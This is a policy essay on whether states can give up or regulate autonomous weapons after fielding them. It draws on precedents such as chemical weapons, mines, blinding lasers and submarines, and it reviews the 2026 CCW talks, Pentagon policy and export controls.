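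The penalties may discourage future refusals. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's annual value. Lin blocked many of the measures, and government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since. Still, a smaller laboratory might not be able to risk such a loss or pay for months of litigation.

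Harsh treatment could also reduce the Pentagon's access to expertise, as Johansen and Kruck's theory suggests. A laboratory that earns most of its money from civilian customers might refuse to sell to the armed forces rather than sign a contract that could later put its other business at risk. If several leading laboratories did that, military AI could slow down more than it did when Anthropic kept its two limits. However, OpenAI signed its deal on the day of the penalties, which is early evidence against laboratories responding this way.

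## Whether states have given up weapons they had already fielded

A company can withhold a weapon before selling it, but once a state's armed forces own it, only the state can withdraw it. States rarely do so, though a few have destroyed very large arsenals. By July 2023, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, roughly 72,000 tonnes. Finland had destroyed about a million anti-personnel mines by the end of 2015, but ten years later it was leaving the treaty that had required their destruction.

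A state can give up a type of weapon entirely, keep a smaller number or limit how it uses them. Giving up a weapon means destroying the stock and promising not to replace it. A limit on use may leave the whole arsenal in place but rule out certain targets, places or methods. Requiring a person to approve each attack would be a limit on use, so the well-known bans on possessing weapons may not be the best guide to whether that requirement would last.

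Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count arms control as a success if it changes how states behave, even if some states cheat or the restraint eventually breaks down. Even by that generous standard, they call successful arms control "the exception rather than the rule".

### Weapons that tolerate rules and weapons that resist them

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Sean Watts, an American law professor and military lawyer, identifies six traits that make a weapon easy or hard to regulate. He draws on attempts to regulate weapons from the medieval ban on crossbows to the treaty on cluster munitions.

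Whether states give up a weapon depends most on how effective it is. They seldom give up one that wins battles or can reach enemies that other weapons can't. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons cause severe burns, but they can reach soldiers inside bunkers, so states restricted their use near civilians and kept using them against troops. Weapons that disrupt existing military power also tend to be hard to regulate. The Church's ban on crossbows failed to protect mounted knights from them, and Britain failed to abolish the submarines that threatened its navy.

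Rules are also more likely when a weapon causes wounds that military doctors can't treat in the usual way, such as those from fragments that don't show up on an X-ray, or when it is notorious. Campaigners can build up that notoriety over many years. Novelty has sometimes helped and sometimes hindered regulation, since states accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons but resisted them for submarines.

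Watts found that widely deployed weapons are "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof", and somewhat easier to restrict than to ban. This finding supports the warning that fielding a weapon makes a ban harder, but not the claim that it makes every rule impossible.

In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the six traits to these weapons and judged a meaningful treaty unlikely in the immediate future, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later there is still no binding treaty. States may prefer to keep a weapon of unknown value until they learn what they would be giving up. But if they learn that it is as useful as its makers promise, agreement could become harder.

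Watts's list of weapon traits explains past outcomes better than it predicts future ones. He does not say how much each trait should count, so the list can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact. Poison, for example, is disruptive, which should make it resist regulation, but it is also treacherous and repulsive, and states banned it. Watts also accepts that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's technical traits.

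### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often point to the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986, and the Red Cross helped them compare the lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had fielded such a laser. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser ban as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which it says do not exist yet.

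Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development during the negotiations, though it seems to have intended them mainly to disable sights and sensors. In early 1995, manufacturers advertised two types that could be used against people, which persuaded some governments that the problem was no longer remote.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, rejects the comparison with blinding lasers in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combines her own study of weapons bans with Watts's and lists twelve conditions that help a ban succeed, such as when the weapon is weak, a substitute is available, the rule is narrow and outsiders can identify violations. She finds that only one of the twelve, an active civil society campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

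The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up much less than a ban on autonomous weapons would. They could still use lasers to aim weapons, even if a beam accidentally blinded someone, and they could dazzle an enemy temporarily instead. They also knew what permanently blinding lasers would do, so they could judge what they were giving up. An autonomous weapon may react faster than any person or operate where no person could survive, and a state that gave it up would find some of those abilities hard to replace.

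Crootof's list is a better argument against a total ban than against narrower rules. A drone whose operator marks the target before the link fails can replace an autonomous one in many attacks, so the condition about substitutes is met in some uses but not others. Crootof expects that states may regulate autonomous weapons even if they will not ban them, and she proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols on questions such as accountability and proliferation.

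The laser ban also doesn't show whether states will give up a weapon they have fielded. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, argues that states have already fielded autonomous weapons. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, traces them back to 1943, when the United States first used a torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered towards them. A treaty now would come more than 80 years after fielding if weapons like that count, but it might still come early if only machines that hunt people or vehicles in complex surroundings do.

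### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival states might agree to limit a weapon if each could check that the other was complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that they often can't, because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see how to win a war against the inspected country.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Suppose a secret programme has a probability *a* of producing the weapon in a given period. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival notices it with probability *t*. The weapon is worth *G* to the cheat and the programme costs *c*. A cheat that is caught, or that reveals the finished weapon, loses benefits worth *V* that the agreement would have brought. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the agreement holds when:

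(*a* + *t*(1 − *a*)) × *V* ≥ *a* × *G* − *c*

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. If *a* is 0.2, *V* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1, the gain is 7, so the rival needs at least a 62.5% chance of noticing an unfinished programme to deter cheating. Satellites and spies that give it a 70% chance are enough without inspectors. If they give it only a 40% chance, it also needs inspectors, and the other state has to decide whether they would learn anything too dangerous to reveal.

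In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, states agreed to limit battleships, a weapon they had already fielded. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of large warships each and Japan 315,000. It had no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have caught the switch, but Britain refused to admit them. It feared they would also discover how few military supplies it had, and that France would then stop trusting its promise of help against Germany.

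Inspections can sometimes verify that states have given up fielded weapons, as they did under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had both fielded these missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. They settled on a narrower scheme, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, which eliminated an entire class of fielded weapons from their arsenals. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

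Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had dismantled its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman find that it did so because it feared for Saddam Hussein's survival. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as proof that he still had something to hide, which helped bring about the 2003 war.

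The theory applies best to rivals who already want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that states must be willing to make a deal before the question of how to verify it arises. The theory also applies less well to humanitarian treaties. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mainly on members' own reports, yet its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines.

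### Chemical weapons

In 1899, before they had fielded such weapons in large numbers, European powers agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The agreement did not stop them from developing gas weapons or using them in the First World War. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and all the main armies on the Western Front went on to use gas.

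The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. In the Second World War, however, Germany, Britain and the United States held large stocks but did not use them against each other in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies at war more than international disapproval does.

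States banned the possession of chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres. Eight countries declared stockpiles to the treaty's inspection body. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline. Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen, credits the convention's success to its strong institutions and the taboo against chemical weapons.

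Chemical weapons were easier to give up because their military value was modest. The wind could blow gas back onto the army that released it, and troops with masks and protective suits could keep fighting. The National Interest notes that the United States gave up chemical weapons partly because they were unreliable, but Syria's government used them extensively in its civil war. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and then carried out further chemical attacks.

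Chemical weapons also show that a large civilian industry does not rule out a ban. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the usual difficulty of limiting a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by letting inspectors visit civilian chemical plants. Targeting software would be harder to inspect because it can be stored on any computer, whereas a chemical plant stays in one place and has physical evidence in its tanks and pipes.

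### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines are the best example of states banning a cheap weapon that ordinary armies use. Most large armies had them by the end of the Second World War. Watts traces the campaign against them to the late 1960s and early 1970s, so the 1997 treaty banning them followed about 25 years of effort. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

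Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller bomblets, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. The United States dropped more than 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973. A treaty banned the weapons in 2008, and by the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million bomblets.

These were real reductions, and campaigners achieved them even though the weapons were widely deployed. But the United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in both types of weapon, joined neither treaty. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, where Russia was already using its own.

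The withdrawals began in March 2025, when Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

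The five countries that left were only about 3% of the mine treaty's members, but they were among those most likely to need mines. The treaty lasted longest in countries that gave up the least by joining, which is a bad sign for bans on useful weapons. It still had some effect in the five that left. Finland cannot recover the million mines it destroyed and will have to buy or make new ones. Rebuilding a stockpile takes longer than the six months formally required to leave the treaty.

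The five countries also remain bound by an earlier 1996 protocol, which lets armies use mines but requires them to record minefields and keep civilians out of many of them. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) treats that protocol as a better model than the ban. The withdrawals give this view some support, because the five countries left the ban on possessing mines but are still in the protocol that limits their use. However, the protocol also requires less of its members, and armies have often broken such rules during wars.

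The remaining members have not abandoned the bans. Fruet (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that states met in Laos in autumn 2026 to work on cluster munitions.

### Nuclear weapons and lost knowledge

The world's nuclear arsenals fell by more than 80%, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2026. The United States and Russia made most of these reductions, but neither came close to giving up nuclear weapons. Several of the treaties that supported the cuts have since been abandoned. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the medium-range missile treaty and agreements on observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

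South Africa gave up its entire nuclear arsenal, six bombs it had built in secret. It decided to dismantle them in 1989 and had finished by 1991, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President F.W. de Klerk told the public in 1993. By then the Cuban troops who had fought South African forces in Angola had gone home, the Cold War was over and white minority rule was ending, so the government no longer had much use for the bombs. The case shows that a state can reverse a successful weapons programme within a few years, but the conditions were unusual. The countries leaving the mine treaty, by contrast, faced a growing threat from a neighbour.

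*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons can be uninvented, because making them depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If the designers retire without training successors, some of this knowledge disappears, and a later programme would have to invent it again.

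Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, comes from the people who built the first bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, expected to need about six physicists for the theoretical work. The laboratory's technical staff grew to around 3,000, because casting explosives, shaping plutonium and timing detonators proved much harder than expected. They write that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, but copying it still took four years. Producing the plutonium accounted for part of that time. The American bomb designers they interviewed said that even programs with up to a million lines of code did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country had full experience of the work.

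There is also evidence against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, tried to design one from public sources. They produced a credible design, but only on paper, and much of the tacit skill lies in making the parts.

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie argues that the need for tacit knowledge slows nuclear rearmament but does not prevent it. He points out that everyone now knows a bomb is possible, that the nuclear power industry keeps related skills alive, and that a group content with a crude weapon could skip much of the work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the idea to whole organisations and argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling the weapon and the materials, skills and institutions that support it.

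### Armed drones

No treaty has banned armed drones, but governments have tried to control their sale. Since 1987 the members of an informal group called the Missile Technology Control Regime have promised to refuse most exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States first used an armed drone in combat in 2001 and then sold very few abroad.

Buyers found other suppliers. China, which is not a member of the group, sold armed drones in the Middle East and elsewhere, and Turkey developed its own after the United States refused to sell it any. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rule for slower drones, partly so that American companies could compete. According to figures from Scharre cited in *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025), by 2018 more than 90 countries had military drones of some kind and more than 30 had autonomous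 weapons under human supervision.

The limits probably delayed some sales of large drones, but they did little about small ones, which fall below the weight threshold and use parts from hobby shops. Of the cases here, armed drones are technically the closest to autonomous weapons and also the clearest failure.

### The cases side by side

The table's entries for military value and ease of inspection are judgements. The years are counted from a weapon's first wide use in war to a treaty banning its possession, except where noted in the table.

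| Weapon | Fielded before a ban? | Military value | Ease of inspection | Civilian technology base | Years to agreement | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Low against protected troops | Moderate | Large | 78 | Declared stocks destroyed, some use since |
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | Moderate | Low | Small | Over 50 | Over 55 million destroyed, five members gone |
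| Cluster munitions | Yes | High against scattered targets | Low | Small | About 45 | Members' declared stocks destroyed, biggest powers outside |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Very high as a deterrent | High for large missiles, low for warheads | Moderate | No ban accepted by their owners after 81 | About 12,000 left |
| Blinding lasers | No | Low, with substitutes | Low before use, higher afterwards | Large | 9, from first proposal | Ban intact |
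| Armed drones | Yes, no ban | High | High for large ones, low for small ones | Very large | No ban after 25 | Widespread |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, for a few tasks | High against missiles and radars, less proven against people | Very low for software | Very large | No binding rule after 12 years of talks | Spreading, extent unknown |

States fielded chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions on a huge scale and later destroyed most or much of what they had, so fielding alone does not distinguish the successful efforts to get rid of weapons from the failures. Military value is a better guide, especially a weapon's value to the states that expect to fight. The prospects for giving up autonomous weapons look worst on inspection and civilian technology, where these weapons resemble small armed drones much more than chemical weapons or battleships.

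None of the bans on fielded weapons in the table came within 40 years of the weapon's first wide use. Autonomous attack drones have existed for much less time, so the lack of a treaty today is weak evidence that there will never be one, and better evidence that an outright ban would probably come after several more wars.

### Drones, software and the practice of attacking without approval

An autonomous weapon combines a machine, a program and a way of using them, and history gives each a different chance of being reversed.

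States could limit how many large autonomous weapons each side owns, as they did with battleships. Rivals can count robotic aircraft and unmanned warships, at least roughly, without knowing what software they run. The National Interest discusses a hypothetical autonomous fighter jet and notes that developing it would still require test ranges, factories and trained crews, all of which intelligence agencies can watch. States could not limit small drones this way, because hobby factories can make them and people can hide them in garages.

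The software is harder to give up than a nuclear bomb in one respect, because anyone can copy a finished targeting program in seconds. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends instead on knowledge and skills that stay with the people who have them. Deleting the program from every drone would not prove that no copies remained elsewhere. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that an owner could remove the lethal function before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

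Some of the knowledge would still fade, because targeting software needs regular retraining. If an army disbanded the team that does this, ten years later it would have an outdated program and nobody who knew its faults. But civilian companies would continue to train people in image recognition, much as the nuclear power industry preserves some of the skills needed for bombs, so rebuilding the software would be only slightly harder.

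Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that arming takes many periods, which gives the rival time to notice. Switching on software that is already installed takes almost no time, so *a* is close to 1. The expected loss from cheating is then *V*, however good the inspectors are. With the earlier numbers, the cheat loses 10 and gains 39, so the agreement fails even if detection is certain.

Those numbers are based on the assumption that the switch is worth as much as a whole new weapon. If it is worth only 8, because operators with good radio links hit targets almost as often as the weapon does on its own, the net gain falls to 7 and the agreement holds without any inspection. So when a state can cheat instantly, reducing the value of the forbidden setting matters more than improving inspection.

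Inspectors who read the software would also learn how to defeat it. For example, an enemy that knows the weaknesses of a program for telling tanks from lorries can paint its vehicles to fool it. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and no state has yet found a tool for inspecting software that limits what inspectors learn, as the sensor at the missile factory did.

Submarine warfare is the most useful precedent for whether states would stop letting weapons attack without human approval. Every major navy had submarines by the 1930s, so states tried to restrict their use. Under a 1936 agreement, which Germany accepted, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a place of safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection, and it had no room for survivors. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second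 World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states could not keep to the restraint once the practical difficulties became clear.

Unlike obeying the submarine rule, refraining from gas in the same war put an army at little disadvantage. Everyone would have noticed a violation, and the other side could have replied in kind. Under heavy jamming, a rule requiring human approval would be like the submarine rule, because obeying it would mean losing targets. Even where obeying it was only a small disadvantage, the enemy could not easily detect violations, since a drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as one that a person aimed. The fear of reprisal that helped to prevent gas attacks would therefore be weaker.

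### How far to trust the comparison

Seven rows are too few for a precise forecast, and the result depends more on how success is defined than on any fact about autonomous weapons. The table has five fielded weapons other than autonomous ones. If success means that nearly all the main owners gave the weapon up, only chemical weapons qualify, a rate of 20%. If it means that many states destroyed large stocks under a ban, mines and cluster munitions also qualify, and the rate is 60%.

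People also judge a weapon's military value in hindsight. Gas now looks like a poor weapon, but many people in the 1930s expected it to destroy cities. Once states give up a weapon, they stop improving it and have good reason to call it useless. The finding that states give up only weak weapons is therefore partly circular.

Treaty supporters tend to cite mines and lasers, while sceptics cite crossbows and submarines. Less famous cases offer mixed evidence. Britain began making expanding bullets, known as dum-dums, at a factory near Calcutta in the 1890s, and defended them at the Hague conference of 1899. By 1907 it had accepted a ban, partly to protect its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. A great power thus gave up a fielded weapon in about a decade, but it could easily use ordinary bullets instead. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* examines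 agreements beyond the usual American and Russian treaties and finds that states can reach them in tense periods as well as calm ones.

A better study would choose its cases by when regulation began, whatever the result. A project that Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, presented at the University of Oxford partly does this. It covers six historical cases and separates rules made before a weapon's first use, during its early use, and after long, widespread use. Autonomous weapons would fall into more than one group, because automatic ship defences have been in service for decades, while drones that pick out vehicles are in early use at most.

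The largest problem with the comparison is that most successful bans cover an object. A mine is illegal for a treaty member whether it is in a warehouse or a field, and a doctor can recognise the injury from a blinding laser. Lethal autonomy is a set of features rather than an object, and according to Communications of the ACM, states will probably hide its use. Banning it is more like restricting when submarine captains may fire than like banning mines. Rules on how weapons may be used have a worse record in war than the bans campaigners prefer to cite, and the rules on use that lasted either required little sacrifice or were easy for an enemy to check.

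## When rules can still take effect

Governments can regulate a weapon at six stages: research, design, purchase, export, deployment and use. They can still regulate it at most of these stages after it has been fielded.

| Point | What a rule could require | After fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No public money for certain work | Mostly closed, because the knowledge exists |
| Design | A control link, an approval step, a record of each attack | Open for software updates and the next model |
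| Purchase | Only weapons with those features | Reopens with every order |
| Export | A licence, with conditions on the buyer | Reopens with every sale |
| Deployment | Only certain areas, or only with trained supervisors | Open |
| Use | Limits on targets, search area and search time | Open |

Purchase rules take effect faster for drones than for warships because armies replace drones sooner. Suppose an army owns 10,000 drones that select their own targets, and each year it fires, loses or scraps a quarter of those left. If every new drone must wait for an operator's approval before attacking, about 4,200 of the old ones will remain after three years and 2,400 after five. A navy that replaces one ship in thirty each year would still have five-sixths of its old fleet after five years. Ukraine uses up drones so quickly that a new specification could apply to most of its stock within months.

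A purchase rule does not stop soldiers from loading the old software onto the new drones, so updates need their own rule. Countries that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check that any new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. But it is unclear when an update turns an old weapon into a new one, which is a serious gap for weapons with optional autonomy. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 planning meeting, France and the United States both listed reviews of modified weapons among the questions that diplomats had not settled.

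### The Geneva talks from 2013 to 2026

States have mainly pursued an international rule through the CCW, a 1980 framework treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. They held three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 states agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

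In 2023 the group received a more specific task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as UNODA (2025) restated it. The last phrase let every government take part, because the result could become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and members wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group needed nearly all three years, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings.

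The report describes autonomous weapons and covers the law that applies to them, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. It requires that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Italy noted at the September meeting that the agreed human control can be direct or indirect, which allows a commander to set the limits of a search and take no further part.

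Delegations also cut a good deal from the text to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and did not mention ethics. France wanted more work on testing and on whether a weapon should be allowed to change the limits of its own mission.

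### What states decided in November 2026

Two proposals for the next stage came out in October. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Løvold described both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia.

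On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The first such resolution, in 2023, received 164 votes, including that of the United States, which changed sides under a new administration. Armies fielded a great many drones between the two votes. If fielding were steadily eroding support for rules, the total should have fallen further, though most of the 163 states in favour have few autonomous weapons to give up.

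The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The conference closed on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one.

Members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. According to the legal news service Jurist, members will decide whether it is binding only after the drafting is finished, and the experts are to recommend whether it should be. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called this a "softened agreement". It keeps the 2028 deadline from Schialer's plan but drops the commitment to a protocol.

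Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates that support in its title, because according to Jurist the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating an instrument. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they would make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so even that majority could not adopt a rule over another member's objection.

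Russia opposed new restrictions most firmly. At the September meeting it saw no convincing argument for them, wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, and said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. During the conference, its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia also insists that states discuss the subject only in the CCW, where it has a veto.

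The United States was more willing to work on the details. It praised the agreed paragraphs on human judgement and asked for more meetings over several years, specialist subgroups on law and technology, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. But it wanted the outcome to be voluntary. Its requests would probably improve the text and delay it.

China said in September that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. This position commits China to very little, since it could accept or reject a binding text on those terms.

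European governments took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. France was ready to negotiate but also to accept less. Britain asked for a mandate with "broad support" and did not call for a treaty.

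Thöni called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts may now draft a whole instrument rather than a list of elements, but in 2028 the states that opposed a treaty can take back anything they conceded.

### How long a binding rule would take

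A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998, two years and nine and a half months later. They adopted the most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left after wars, in November 2003, and it took effect almost three years later. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in mid-November 2028 and accepted it as quickly as the laser protocol, it would take effect in early September 2031.

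That is an optimistic date, because states would have to agree on a binding text as soon as the experts finished. The table compares it with three other possibilities, the last of which is based on the pace of the cluster munitions treaty, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW from February 2007.

| Path | Text adopted | Binding from |
|---|---|---|
| CCW members adopt a protocol when drafting ends | November 2028 | September 2031 |
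| They need two more years to negotiate it | November 2030 | September 2033 |
| They choose a non-binding text | November 2028 | Never |
| Willing states start separate talks in February 2027 | May 2028 | August 2030 |

The Pentagon plans to move faster than any of these, with more than 200,000 attack drones due by 2027 and its cheap cruise missiles by 2030. On the quickest CCW path, a rule would come more than three and a half years after the attack drone deadline, but before 2032, when the Air Force expects to have all its drone wingmen.

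These dates exaggerate the problem in some ways. They are based on numbers of aircraft, and nobody has said how many of those will be able to select a target. Fielding plans also fall behind schedule, as Replicator's did. And a state can follow a rule before it is legally bound. The Pentagon announced a policy against blinding lasers in September 1995, a month before states adopted the protocol. The United States did not become a party until 2009, so the policy applied to American forces for 13 years before the protocol did.

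In another way the comparison is too generous, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and the 20 needed to bring it into force could all be countries without autonomous weapons. The date when the main owners of these weapons accept the rule is more useful, but no earlier protocol gives a good estimate of it.

### American policy and conditions set by Congress

Directive 3000.09 already applies, so changing it is the quickest way to regulate the largest buyer. In the version issued in 2023, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The armed services must repeat testing if a weapon's behaviour changes, for example because its software has learned from new data. These requirements cover design, purchase and updates, the stages where treaty drafters have made the least progress. But the deputy defence secretary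 can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent, which is when pressure to skip them would be strongest.

Policy made this quickly is also easy to undo. The June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, which ended by late September at the latest, and each yearly review after that could tighten or loosen the rules. Other governments therefore have little reason to make concessions in return for the directive's current terms.

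Congress can make a rule last longer, but so far it has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, so legislators would learn about a weaker policy after it takes effect. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed and which reviews it has waived.

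Congress could do more by refusing to pay for any attack drone that lacks an approval step or does not record who or what selected each target. It passes a defence authorisation act every year, usually in December, so a spending condition in next year's act could apply by the end of 2027. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply, because the Pentagon could not otherwise buy the drones they are developing for it. However, the condition would bind only the United States, and its opponents would argue that China had accepted nothing similar.

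### Exports and investors

An exporting government can set conditions without waiting for an agreement. It can refuse a licence, or require the maker to remove target-selection software from a drone before export. It also keeps some influence after the sale if the drone needs updates to recognise new enemy vehicles. American export policy helped end the country's production of cluster bombs. Textron, the last American maker, announced in 2016 that it would stop, a few months after Washington suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia. The company blamed the difficulty of getting approval for foreign sales.

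Autonomous drones have more suppliers, so one supplier's refusal is less likely to stop production. The main forum for coordinating export controls on arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States and Turkey. It decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions, and China and Israel do not belong. Export controls therefore work best at delaying the spread of advanced systems, which have few other sellers.

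Investors can refuse to hold shares in a weapon's maker, and a government can require them to. Belgium banned investment in the makers of cluster munitions in 2007, a year before states agreed on a treaty banning the weapons. Fund managers could apply that rule because a cluster bomb is easy to recognise. When autonomy is an optional feature of a weapon, a fund would have to know which software a customer switches on. The fund could instead exclude every company that makes armed drones, but most of those drones would remain lawful under the treaties now under discussion.

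Excluding defence companies from investment also depends on making capital scarce, but private money for them is plentiful. If a tenth of potential investors refused to buy Anduril's shares, others could buy them at nearly the same price. A more promising approach is for current owners to demand a condition, such as a record of every attack, while the company still needs their money. The owners would have to accept that the company might lose some sales, which conflicts with the growth their funds depend on.

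### What Washington and Beijing have said

A shared limit between the United States and China would weaken the argument that restraint only helps a rival. The two countries' presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

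In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached a narrower agreement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts included that commitment, and it concerned a single, well-defined decision. The phrase "military decisions" covers everything from planning a campaign to releasing one drone. An officer who draws a box on a map and launches a drone to find tanks inside it is involved in the decision, so the wording Bessent reported might permit the weapons that a treaty would restrict.

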